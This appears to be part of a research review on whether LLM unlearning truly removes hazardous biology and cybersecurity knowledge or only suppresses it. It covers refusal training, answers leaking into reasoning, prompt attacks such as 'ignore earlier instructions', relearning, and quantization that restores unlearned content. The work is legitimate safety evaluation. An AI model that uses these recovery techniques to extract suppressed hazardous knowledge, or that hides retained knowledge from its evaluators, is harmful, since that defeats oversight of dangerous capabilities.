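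Zhong and colleagues' method, also called DUET, starts from a refusing prompt as well. They instruct a frozen copy of the model to decline questions on the subject, record its 1,000 highest logits for the first token of the reply, and train the model to produce those logits without the instruction. Accuracy falls to 29.40% in biology and 26.60% in cybersecurity, close to guessing. Multiple-choice scoring usually uses the first token too, so the training can directly change the logits used in the test. In Chen and colleagues' first control, an instruction to refuse lowered forced-choice accuracy by 20 points without any change to the weights. DUET trains a model to respond as if such an instruction were present, so some of its low score may come from the same kind of suppression rather than from removal of the knowledge.

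Zhong and colleagues tested whether a user could undo the effect by telling the model to ignore earlier instructions. On 500 Harry Potter questions, this raised the score of the model with a refusing prompt from 4.52 to 37.62, but DUET's only from 5.98 to 7.27. They take this as a sign of robustness, but the test is easy for DUET because its prompt contains no earlier instruction to ignore.

Some researchers add "I don't know" to the options, hoping that a model without the knowledge will choose it. Gu and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods often chose this fifth option. The models chose it about as often after the team replaced its text with "I like the weather in California", because they were avoiding the first four answer letters regardless of what the fifth option said. When the team shuffled the options, the NPO model chose "I don't know"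 19.24% of the time and the remark about the weather 17.65%, both near the 20% expected from guessing.

### Answers left in the reasoning

A reasoning model can refuse in its final reply and still state the answer in the reasoning before it. *R-TOFU* tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. One version of refusal fine-tuning, called Answer IDK, replaced the final answer in the training examples with "I don't know". It kept the original reasoning as context but left it out of the loss, so the forget-set examples didn't train the model to change that reasoning.

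They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, separately for the final reply and for the reasoning. The reasoning score combines word overlap and similarity in meaning, both measured step by step, with GPT-4o's judgement of how much the reasoning still reveals the answer. On the smallest forget set, 1% of the data, Answer IDK scored 0.92 for the reply and 0.08 for the reasoning. With 5% of the data, the scores were 0.77 and 0.004. Someone who read only the final replies would think the model had forgotten most of the data, even though its reasoning still revealed the answers.

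A version called Direct IDK trains the model to state ignorance in both its reasoning and its reply. After four passes through the training data, the model seemed to have forgotten the answers completely when it could reason as usual. The researchers then made it skip its reasoning, either by inserting an empty reasoning section or by filling the section with a short remark that the question needed little thought, and the overlap with the true answers was high again. Perhaps the model had learned to begin its refusal in the reasoning, so skipping the reasoning also skipped the refusal.

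These overlap scores need a baseline, however. The model scored about 0.40 on ROUGE-L for one forget set before it had seen any of the invented authors, and training on them raised the score to 0.74. Only a score well above 0.40 suggests that the model has kept the facts.

### Reworded questions and follow-ups

Most unlearning methods do not train refusals, but the forgetting they produce can also depend on the form of the question. Zhong and colleagues rewrote their Harry Potter questions as passages for the model to continue. SimNPO, which does not train refusals, had lowered the score on the questions from 32.13 to 17.60. On the passages, the SimNPO model scored 31.29 and the refusal-trained model scored 35.67, both above the original model's 26.48, so neither showed any forgetting in this format.

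Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*. They tested eight methods on WMDP's biology questions in three model families, using prompts that were reworded, translated or padded with irrelevant text. Most methods, including RMU, resisted these prompts, but with one called ELM, changing the prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy. Four of the resistant methods had also lowered the model's score on a short test of general knowledge. A model that has become worse in general will also resist such prompts, so in those four cases robustness is poor evidence of targeted removal.

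Jang and colleagues used both generation scoring and forced-choice scoring. When a model answered with something other than a letter, they scored the question as 25% instead of 0 so that a refusal would not look like exceptional forgetting. The two scores agreed closely, and they conclude that refusals and badly formatted answers were not masking knowledge in these models. This is expected, since none of the eight methods relies mainly on teaching the model to say "I don't know". The result cannot be generalized to models trained that way.

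A follow-up question tests whether a refusal lasts. Gu and colleagues took a model already unlearned with RMU, trained it to say "I don't know", and asked again whenever it refused. It refused 63.41% of the questions the first time but only 26.17% both times, so it gave up about six in ten of its refusals. That doesn't necessarily mean the knowledge survived, because a model can give up a refusal and then invent an answer. The second replies are evidence of knowledge only if they are correct more often than guesses would be.

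Refusals can also hide what a model knows in tests for dangerous capabilities. Epifantsev and colleagues note that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks draw partly on benchmark scores. If a model refuses, the developer learns little about how much it could help an attacker, because a jailbreak might get around the refusal. Multiple-choice questions avoid many refusals, but they cannot test whether a model can write a long plan or carry out a task. For that, a developer can test a version of the model trained not to refuse. This training changes the weights, so the test changes more than the question format.

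### When no format brings the answer back

Chen and colleagues ran four further tests of FASD on Qwen3-VL-8B. They placed an irrelevant passage before each question, paraphrased it, told the model to ignore its habit of refusing, or began its reply with "The correct answer is:". Accuracy stayed between 1.67% and 3.89%. They conclude that no intact knowledge is left to bring out.

The paper's own main results give a reason for doubt. The benchmark includes a separate test set about the same forgotten people, with reworded questions and altered portraits. On this set, FASD lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score only from 60.83% to 40.00%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's from 41.67% to 35.83%. The forgetting carried over well in only the smallest of the three models tested, Qwen3-VL-4B, whose score fell from 49.17% to 7.50%. Paraphrasing alone had no effect on the 8B model, so the altered portraits probably made the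 difference. FASD may have taught that model not to answer when shown particular pictures, while leaving much of its knowledge about the people in them.

The forced-choice and rotation tests all used the original portraits, so they could not have revealed this. If a model answers correctly more often than chance in a new format, it still has the knowledge. Otherwise, the result shows only that this format did not bring out any knowledge, and there is no complete list of formats to try.

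## Experiments that try to bring the knowledge back

A relearning test trains the model a little further, unlike a test that only rewords the questions. If the training material includes the lost answers, the model may learn them again. Researchers can avoid this by training on some of the forgotten facts and testing on unrelated ones. Suppose a model seems to have forgotten that Pac-Man came out in 1980 and that Juan Carlos became king of Spain in 1975. If training on the Pac-Man date brings back the Spanish one, the Spanish date was still stored in the model's weights, because it can't be worked out from the Pac-Man date.

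The model in the earlier example retained the answers to 76 of 100 questions but had learned to refuse every question. Researchers could train it on the correct answers to 80 of the questions and then test it on the other 20. If the training stops the model from refusing, it should get about 15 of the 20 right. A model that never learned the material can only guess, and should get about 5 right.

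### Deeb and Roger's split

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced this design. They start from a definition of removal. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the answer if

$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The World Health Organization, for instance, dates from 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost this fact would have ended up with the same weights, apart from chance variation in training. Nobody can compute this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use accuracy on the held-out facts as a stand-in.

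The test only works if the model can't guess the held-out facts from the others, so the team designed four datasets to prevent this. One pairs events of the twentieth century with their years. Another keeps 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, leaving out near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. A third groups the subjects of MMLU into ten categories with little in common. The last assigns random birth years to randomly generated people, and the model has to learn these years before it can forget them. The team ran the unlearning on plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for the relearning and the test, because a model that has lost a fact should have lost it in every format.

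Deeb and Roger divided the forget facts into five parts of 157. They made the model unlearn all five, trained it on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with a different part held out. Most runs used Llama 3 8B. The unlearning methods were RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. For the main results, the team set the strength of each method so that the model lost at most 5% of its retain accuracy. They then computed

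$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after relearning}}{\text{held-out accuracy of the original model after the same training}}.$$

The recovery rate was above 88% in every test. This somewhat overstates the recovery, because the ratio counts correct guesses as recovered knowledge. If the original model scores 80%, a model that guesses on every question has a recovery rate of 31%. A rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 70%, and correcting both scores for guessing lowers the rate to about 83%, which is still most of the knowledge. Stronger unlearning did not change the result much. When the team strengthened RMU until retain accuracy had fallen to 25%, the model still recovered the held-out answers.

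Two control experiments support the result. In one, a model that had never seen the invented birthdays went through the same training on four of the five parts of the data. Its best score on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and picking the best of many runs slightly inflates the score. So the training did not teach the model the held-out birthdays.

For the other control, Deeb and Roger built a model that would certainly still have the knowledge after unlearning. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to learn whose birthdays to hide. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 32%, compared with 72% on the retain set, and relearning raised forget accuracy to 92%.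 This experiment is their closest to testing a model that refuses selectively, since later layers block an answer that earlier layers can still supply. But Deeb and Roger used gradient difference to produce the blocking and did not test refusal fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger prefer their design to *relearning time*, an older measure that counts how many training steps on the forgotten answers a model needs to regain them. That count has to be compared with the count for a model retrained without the knowledge, and such retraining takes too much compute when the knowledge was acquired in pretraining. Some methods also deliberately make a model slow to fine-tune, so it would appear to lack knowledge it still has. Deeb and Roger tried their own test on a model protected in this way. After a long search for suitable training settings, the protected model did as well as the original model after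 the same training.

### What the relearning data contains

Later researchers have adopted the split. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) unlearns the whole forget set, retrains the model on 80% of it and tests it on the remaining 20%. The paper calls the difference in accuracy before and after retraining the "relearning gap". Other work still trains on the answers it tests. *BLADE* (2026) trained unlearned models for one pass through TOFU's forget set and then tested them on the same set. Both the paper's own method and a competing one did badly, but this design cannot distinguish facts that returned from facts the model just learned.

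A retrained reference helps with this problem, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses one. Its relearning test is also one of the few to include a model trained to say "I don't know". When the researchers trained several TOFU models on the forget set, ROUGE scores rose quickly for this model and for those unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO, while the retrained reference resisted relearning best. At face value, these results show that the refusing model had kept the facts.

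However, the choice of ROUGE, which measures word overlap, weakens that conclusion. The paper plots each model's gain over its starting score, and a refusing model starts with far less overlap than a retrained model that guesses. Once the refusing model answers in the usual form, it gains a lot of overlap even if every answer is wrong. Counting correct answers would have been a fairer comparison.

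Some researchers retrain the model on texts that leave out the forgotten facts. The texts in *BLUR* (2025) don't answer any of the test questions. They range from general college biology to 20 paragraphs of lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text. All of them reversed the unlearning to some degree, and the effect grew with the overlap between the relearning text and the data used for unlearning. Lorem ipsum cannot teach biology, so any real answers it brought back were already in the model. Results from general biology texts are harder to interpret, because those texts might supply background that makes the answers easier to guess.

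*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the cause of these failures, so overlap in subject may matter less than similar syntax. If that is right, the unlearning in these models depends partly on the form of a sentence, as one would expect of a learned response to certain kinds of question.

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) criticises relearning tests more broadly. Further training can put new information into a model, and if the forget and retain sets are related, training on the retain set alone may reteach forgotten facts. The paper also found that the success of relearning depends heavily on the data's format. An examiner who knows how a developer unlearned the model may therefore recover more knowledge from the same weights than one who doesn't.

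### Training on arithmetic

In 2026 an independent researcher took six existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each unlearned with a different method, and trained them on the arithmetic word problems of GSM8K, which have no connection to biology. The original model got 73.2% of WMDP's biology questions right under forced-choice scoring. In the table, ILU is an addition to the basic method.

| Unlearning method | WMDP biology before (%) | WMDP biology after (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
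|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 |
| "I don't know" training (IDK+AP) | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 |

The biology score rose in all six models. In the gradient-difference model, MMLU also rose by 30 points, so the training had probably repaired general damage to the model. General improvement is not the obvious explanation for the other five methods. RMU stands out because it regained 92% of the lost accuracy through training on problems unrelated to biology.

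The refusal-trained model regained the least, about 14% of its loss. However, this version of IDK+AP is a poor example of a model that merely refuses, because it had changed in ways that went well beyond learning to decline some biology questions. Before the arithmetic training, it scored only 35.2% on multiple-choice questions, and its MMLU score was low too. It had also stopped refusing harmful requests, which the original model refused 98% of the time. Its small recovery therefore does not necessarily contradict Gu and colleagues, who found that IDK+AP left multiple-choice accuracy high.

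The researcher also checked whether safety refusals were hiding the answers. Only the RMU model with ILU allowed a clean test. Switching off refusals lowered its refusal rate from 98% to 0%, but its biology score did not improve, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 points. Arithmetic training raised the same model's biology score by 24 points, so something other than the safety refusal was suppressing those answers.

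Higher accuracy can also overstate how much knowledge has returned. In a related experiment, the researcher altered the activations of the two RMU models instead of training them, which again raised their biology scores. The researcher then had the models explain the answers that had changed from wrong to right. The explanation supported the answer in only 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. In the rest, it contradicted the answer, did not support it or made no sense. A smaller check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern.

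Lucky guesses account for part of this. RMU scored 53.9% after the change in activations. By the usual correction for guessing, the model would know 38.5% of the answers and guess another 15.4% correctly, so more than a quarter of its right answers would be lucky. Damage from unlearning probably accounts for some of the rest. Even on questions the models had answered correctly all along, the explanation supported the answer only 60% to 63% of the time. The samples were small, and a model that gives a muddled explanation may still know the fact. Still, forced-choice accuracy can exaggerate how much knowledge has come back, much as generation scoring exaggerates how much a refusing model has forgotten.

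In 2024, researchers reversed much of RMU's effect without further training, restoring about 71% of the lost accuracy in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. In 2026, another researcher found that a model put through LUNAR unlearning could again answer many questions about invented contracts it had supposedly forgotten.

### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Unlearning can also come undone by accident. Developers often compress a model before releasing it by storing each weight with fewer bits, a step called *quantization*. With $N$ bits per weight, the simplest method rounds each weight $w$ in a block to

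$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{Round}\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}.$$

If the largest weight in the block is 200, the step $\Delta$ is 25 at 4 bits, so every weight between −12.5 and 12.5 rounds to 0. At 8 bits the step is only about 1.6. Rounding does not use the forget set, so it cannot add knowledge to the model. If the model can reproduce a forgotten text after rounding, it still contained that text beforehand.

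The text can come back because unlearning usually changes each weight by very little. When Sadhu and colleagues applied gradient ascent to all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical change (the root mean square) was $1.21 \times 10^{-6}$. They put the 4-bit rounding step at about $8.4 \times 10^{-4}$, which is

$$\frac{8.4 \times 10^{-4}}{1.21 \times 10^{-6}} \approx 694$$

times larger. (The paper prints 828 for this ratio, which does not follow from its own two figures.) Suppose a weight was 0.0042 before unlearning, exactly five steps from zero. Afterwards it is 0.00420121, and rounding takes it straight back to 0.0042. It would have had to move by half a step, nearly 350 times as far, to reach a different value.

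Weights already close to a rounding boundary are an exception. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of this size pushes about one in 694 across a boundary, and rounding then moves each of those by a whole step. Rounding therefore erases the change in nearly every weight but magnifies it in a few. This explains why rounding might undo unlearning, but not how much knowledge will return.

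Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured this on MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. The table shows some of their results for the Harry Potter books. Each score is the ROUGE overlap between the model's continuation of a passage and the original text. "Retain term" here means a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
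|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain term | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain term | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At full precision, models trained with the two methods that have a retain term score slightly below a model that never saw the books, which looks like excellent unlearning. After rounding to 4 bits, they reproduce most of what the original model reproduces at 4 bits. The model that never saw the books hardly changes, so rounding alone does not create this overlap. Rounding to 8 bits has little effect, as the smaller step would suggest. Gradient ascent alone still gives a score of zero after rounding, but only because it has destroyed the model, which also scores zero on the retain set.

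Across the methods that try to preserve the model's usefulness, the unlearned models at full precision kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they should have lost, and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Sadhu and colleagues cite this result as "up to 83% recovery", but 83% is an average, and it includes the 21% that was there before rounding. In the most striking case, gradient ascent with a retain term, applied to the books, the share rose from 13% to 89%.

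Sadhu and colleagues found much smaller effects in 2026 when they measured the change in accuracy after rounding a model to 4 bits, but their reported figures disagree, so it is hard to tell exactly how small. Their introduction gives gains of 0.06 to 0.07 for gradient-based methods on WMDP biology with Llama-3.1-8B, while their abstract gives gains of up to 0.05. The results table for that setting gives 0.050 for gradient ascent on all layers and 0.027 for gradient ascent on three. For Qwen-3-8B on the cybersecurity questions, the gain for gradient ascent is 0.017 in one table and 0.233 in another. They report using 100 forget questions, so a gain of 0.05 is five more correct answers. The Llama model with that gain had also fallen to 0.235 on MMLU, about the level of guessing, so its answers are weak evidence of knowledge.

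The two papers may disagree largely because they measure different things. Reciting a memorised passage depends on many weights, and the MUSE score is high only if the model gets long stretches right. A multiple-choice score depends on how the model ranks four options, and the unlearning may have changed that ranking in ways that rounding does not reverse.

Surviving quantization does not show that the knowledge was removed, either. Zhang and colleagues propose using a higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, so that more of the changes exceed the rounding step. At 4 bits, this lowers the overlap for gradient ascent with a retain term from 75.6 to 16.4. Sadhu and colleagues enlarge every small change in the selected layers to the size of the rounding step after training. Either remedy can make a change survive rounding, but the change may still only hide the answer. LUNAR concentrates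 its changes in a single matrix, and Sadhu and colleagues found that rounding raised its biology score on Llama only from 0.621 to 0.638. A developer could make a refusal survive compression in the same way while the model keeps the knowledge.

### Weak tests and missing baselines

A relearning test that brings nothing back is hard to interpret. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that training a model that had unlearned facts about images on 20% of the forgotten images raised its accuracy on the forget set only from 29.3% to 30.6%, and concludes that the forgetting was effective. The same result would follow if the training had been too weak to bring back suppressed knowledge. To rule this out, researchers need to run the same training on a model known to have the hidden knowledge, as Deeb and Roger did with their half-frozen model.

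Further training recovered little knowledge in *Unlearning That Lasts*, where the model had learned to answer forget-set questions with "No idea". The forget set covered five topics. After training on two of them, the model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics at 200 steps, 8 at 600 and 9 at 1,000. In another test, the researchers trained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of 20 questions and asked it the rest. It got 0 of 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10 right. By comparison, a model unlearned with a version of NPO designed to resist relearning reached 58% after training on facts outside the forget set, so further training can restore answers on this benchmark.

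These results make it less likely that the model was hiding everything behind one general habit of saying "No idea", but it could still have a separate habit for each topic or fact. It had learned to limit its refusals fairly closely to the chosen topics, so practice at answering questions on two of them might have little effect on its answers about the other three. Deeb and Roger say that their test could fail in this way if a model hid each fact in a different place. The sample is also small, and a model able to answer 15% of the questions would still get 0 of 18 right about one time in 20.

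Researchers also need a baseline to interpret a successful recovery. Suppose relearning raises an unlearned model's held-out accuracy from 25% to 45%. If the same training raises a model that never knew the facts from 25% to 40%, perhaps because it improves at ruling out implausible options, only five of the 20 points are evidence of stored knowledge. Researchers can easily make this comparison for invented facts such as the birthdays, but WMDP has no obvious reference model. Deeb and Roger's results on WMDP therefore depend on how well they separated the questions from one another. Their design also does not extend to skills such as programming, which cannot be divided into unrelated parts.

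## Circuit Attribution Divergence and the refusing model

Relearning tests and changes of question format reveal retained knowledge only if researchers choose the right training data or question. In May 2026, Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu proposed a measure that doesn't depend on either choice, called *Circuit Attribution Divergence* (CAD). They find the circuit that produces the right answers in the original model, then measure how much its contribution has changed after unlearning. On their account, a model that has only learned to refuse will have a CAD near 0, because its circuit is still intact.

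### How EAP-IG scores a connection

Sadhu and colleagues find the circuit using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The method treats a model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each node's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier nodes, and an *edge* is the connection from one earlier node to a later one.

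The direct way to test an edge is *activation patching*, which uses two prompts with different answers. The clean prompt might be "Tirana, the capital of", and the corrupted one might name Brasilia instead. Researchers run the model on the clean prompt but give one edge the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. If the model's preference for Albania over Brazil shrinks, that edge matters to the answer. Testing every edge takes a lot of compute because each needs its own run, and even GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 32,491 edges.

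Plain edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Take an edge from node $u$ to node $v$, with activation $z_u$ on the clean prompt $s$ and $z'_u$ on the corrupted one. Let the loss $L$ be the negative of the preference for the clean answer. The edge's score is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\mathsf T}\, \nabla_v L(s).$$

The first factor is the change in the edge's signal, and the second is how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the input of $v$.

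This estimate fails when the loss is flat at the clean prompt. Suppose a single activation $z$ is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is $-\min(z, 1)$. Patching the edge raises the loss from −1 to 0, so its true effect is 1. But the loss is constant around $z = 3$, so the gradient and the score are both 0.

EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. With $x$ and $x'$ for the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the words at the model's input) of the clean and corrupted prompts, and $m$ for the number of points, the score becomes

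$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\mathsf T}\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\Big).$$

If the activation in the example is proportional to the blend, its values at the five points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is −0.2 and the score is $(0-3)\times(-0.2) = 0.6$. With more points, the score approaches the true value of 1. Hanna and colleagues settled on five points.

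Hanna and colleagues also test whether a circuit is *faithful*, because high scores alone do not make it trustworthy. A circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. In GPT-2 small, they looked for circuits that contained 1–2% of the edges and kept at least 85% of the model's performance. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used EAP-IG on many checkpoints and searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80%. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses EAP-IG as its primary baseline.

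### The circuit for biology answers

Sadhu and colleagues apply EAP-IG to WMDP in five steps:

1. For each of 50 forget-set questions, they write a clean prompt that ends with the right answer and a corrupted prompt that has a wrong answer in the same place. They pad the prompts to equal length so that the two can be blended token by token.
2. They move from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in five steps, writing the blend as $h_\alpha = (1-\alpha)h_{\text{corr}} + \alpha h_{\text{clean}}$.
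3. They compute the gradient of the difference between the model's outputs for the right answer on the two prompts, with respect to each edge's activation.
4. This gives each edge a score for each question. They average the absolute values over the 50 questions.
5. They add up the scores of the edges that enter each MLP and keep the five MLPs with the highest totals.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biology, the top five MLPs are in layers 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29, where 31 is the last layer. The next five, in layers 15, 20, 16, 21 and 17, extend the circuit to ten MLPs. The top five stayed the same with three blending steps instead of five, and with 20 questions instead of 50. The computation takes about 20 minutes on one GPU. Splitting the model across several GPUs turns every score into zero without an error message.

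The rule keeps a fixed number of MLPs, unlike a search for the smallest faithful circuit. It also leaves out attention heads, although Sadhu and colleagues cite evidence that Qwen models store some of their facts in them.

These prompts already contain the answer. Because the models read from left to right, everything before the answer produces the same activations in both prompts, and only the answer and whatever follows it can contribute to the scores. Read literally, the procedure finds the MLPs that process an answer they are given, which may not be the ones that recall it. In the Tirana example, by contrast, the two prompts differ in the question, and the model still has to supply the answer.

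### From edge scores to CAD

After unlearning, Sadhu and colleagues run EAP-IG again and compare the new scores with the old ones. They do not look for a new circuit at this stage. Let $C$ be the original circuit, $\theta$ the original weights, $\theta'$ the unlearned weights and $s_e$ the score of edge $e$. CAD is the relative change in the circuit's scores, which can be written as

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{\sum_{e \in C} |s_e(\theta') - s_e(\theta)|}{\sum_{e \in C} |s_e(\theta)|}.$$

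Take three invented edges with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 before unlearning, and 0.2, 0 and 0.1 afterwards. Then

$$\text{CAD} = \frac{0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1}{0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2} = 0.7.$$

(Averaging the three relative changes, 60%, 100% and 50%, also gives 0.7 here, but the two calculations usually differ.)

CAD measures how much the scores change, whether they rise or fall. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if every score falls to zero, which Sadhu and colleagues describe as full collapse. Several of their results are above 1, however, which collapse alone can't explain. If the three scores rose to 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, for example, CAD would be 1.3, even though every edge would contribute more than before.

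Two companion measures track the activations themselves. For a set $S$ of components with activations $h_i$ on the forget set, the *activation shift* is

$$\text{AS}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{\lVert h_i(\theta') - h_i(\theta)\rVert}{\lVert h_i(\theta)\rVert}.$$

An activation of (3, 4) has length 5. If it becomes (3, 1), it has moved a distance of 3, so its shift is 3/5, or 0.6. *AS-C* is the average shift inside the circuit and *AS-NC* is the average outside it. A high AS-NC suggests that the method has disturbed the whole model, so Sadhu and colleagues take a high CAD as evidence of a dismantled circuit only when AS-NC is low.

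### What the paper claims about refusal

Sadhu and colleagues state that a model "fine-tuned to refuse all queries" scores well on forget accuracy but has a Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD) of about 0 on the original circuit, which reveals that the knowledge is suppressed. They list this as the third of four properties of CAD.

Starting from the second property, they argue that a method cannot make CAD large if it never changes the circuit's weights, and that CAD must therefore separate real edits from redirection "by construction". A model trained to refuse would then still have a working circuit.

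Ordinary refusal fine-tuning does not fit this argument well, because it updates all the model's weights, including those in the circuit. The updates may be too small to matter, but that needs to be measured. The second property is also not guaranteed by construction, because the gradient in each score passes through later layers, and editing any of them can change the gradient.

CAD also depends on which output EAP-IG measures. In the earlier four-option example, training raised the refusal logit from −5 to 8 and left the options' logits unchanged. If the output is the difference between the logits of A and B, it is 2 before and after training, and its response to A's logit doesn't change, so CAD would be 0, as claimed. If the output is the probability of A, its response to A's logit is $P(A)(1 - P(A))$, which falls from about 0.154 to 0.0066, a drop of 96%. If all the circuit's scores shrank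 in proportion, CAD would be about 0.96, and the model would seem to have lost nearly its whole circuit even though it had lost nothing. Sadhu and colleagues call their output a "logit difference" but write it as a difference of probabilities, so it is hard to tell which case applies.

### Results for Llama-3.1-8B

The paper's own method, MANSU (Mechanistic-Aligned Null-Space Unlearning), uses the circuit to decide which weights to change. It trains only the MLPs in the circuit and freezes the rest of the model. It applies gradient ascent to the forget-set answers, with a heavy penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on a sample of MMLU questions. It also masks changes to weights to which performance on the retained material is especially sensitive. After at most 30 training steps, a final pass adjusts the changes so that they survive rounding to 4 bits. MANSU's MMLU score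 should be read with some caution because the penalty also uses MMLU questions, though not the ones in the test.

The table gives the results for WMDP's biology questions. GU+SimNPO adds to SimNPO a projection that is meant to protect the retain set.

| Method | Forget accuracy | MMLU | CAD | AS-C | AS-NC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, all layers | 0.260 | 0.235 | 0.523 | 0.523 | 0.311 |
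| Gradient ascent, three layers | 0.547 | 0.483 | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.173 |
| NPO | 0.443 | 0.563 | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.509 |
| SimNPO | 0.250 | 0.295 | 1.433 | 1.433 | 0.870 |
| GU+SimNPO | 0.230 | 0.200 | 1.292 | 1.292 | 0.824 |
| LUNAR | 0.621 | 0.571 | 0.041 | 1.187 | 0.312 |
| MANSU | 0.430 | 0.573 | 1.143 | 0.412 | 0.138 |

SimNPO has the highest CAD, but its forget accuracy and MMLU score are both near chance, so it has probably damaged the model in general. Its AS-NC of 0.870 also suggests this. MANSU has a high CAD and the lowest AS-NC of any unlearned model. The text also describes MANSU's CAD as the highest, but SimNPO's is higher in the table.

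CAD does not track accuracy closely. Gradient ascent on all layers reduces accuracy to chance with a CAD of 0.523, while NPO has a higher CAD but answers 44% of the questions correctly. MANSU and NPO score almost the same on forget accuracy and MMLU, so the case for MANSU on this benchmark depends heavily on the internal measures. With Qwen-3-8B on the cybersecurity questions, MANSU reaches a CAD of 1.053, past the level described as "full collapse", but accuracy falls only from 0.537 to 0.497.

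### LUNAR is the nearest case

None of these models was fine-tuned to refuse. The paper predicts how a model trained to refuse would score but does not measure one. It makes a similar prediction for RMU, which it does not measure either.

LUNAR comes closest to refusal training, because it trains a model to treat forget-set questions like prompts it already declines. Its Circuit Attribution Divergence (CAD) is 0.041 here and between 0.027 and 0.045 across two models and four datasets, which is some evidence for the claim. Gradient ascent on three layers lowered accuracy only slightly more than LUNAR did, but its CAD is about eight times as high.

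But LUNAR did not produce a model that passes the forgetting test. Accuracy fell from 0.763 to 0.621, and after the usual correction for guessing, the model still shows about 72% of its original knowledge. The claim is about a model with very low accuracy and a CAD near 0, and no row of the table has both. The original model also has a CAD of 0, so a low CAD in a model that still answers most questions correctly doesn't show any knowledge that the accuracy score missed.

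LUNAR lowered accuracy on the retain questions from 0.763 to 0.619, almost exactly as much as on the forget questions, so it was not selective in this experiment either. The score is multiple-choice accuracy, so it cannot show whether the model refused to answer open-ended questions.

The choice of benchmark also undermines the first half of the claim, that a refusing model scores well on forget accuracy. Sadhu and colleagues used multiple-choice questions so that the score would not depend on the quality of generated text. If their scoring compares the options, refusing cannot lower the score. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained model kept its high multiple-choice accuracy, so it would fail the ordinary forgetting test and CAD would not be needed to detect it. CAD would be useful for a refusing model whose forced-choice score had also fallen. Chen and colleagues' two controls suggest that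 such models are possible, though neither was fine-tuned to refuse.

### Is LUNAR an edit or a redirection?

Sadhu and colleagues leave LUNAR out of their summary scorecard because, they say, it redirects activations at inference time (while the model runs) and does not edit weights. Elsewhere in the paper, they say it trains one weight matrix in one MLP, which is correct. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*, which introduced LUNAR, and *TULIP* (2026) both give a loss for training the model, and the finished model needs no intervention while it runs.

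So the low CAD cannot come from an absence of weight edits. Sadhu and colleagues' other explanation is that the edited MLP lies outside the circuit. That is possible, but the edit would still affect the circuit, because the circuit includes layer 31, the last layer, and any MLP outside the circuit feeds into at least that layer. The AS-C of 1.187 confirms this, since it means that activations inside the circuit moved, on average, by more than their original length.

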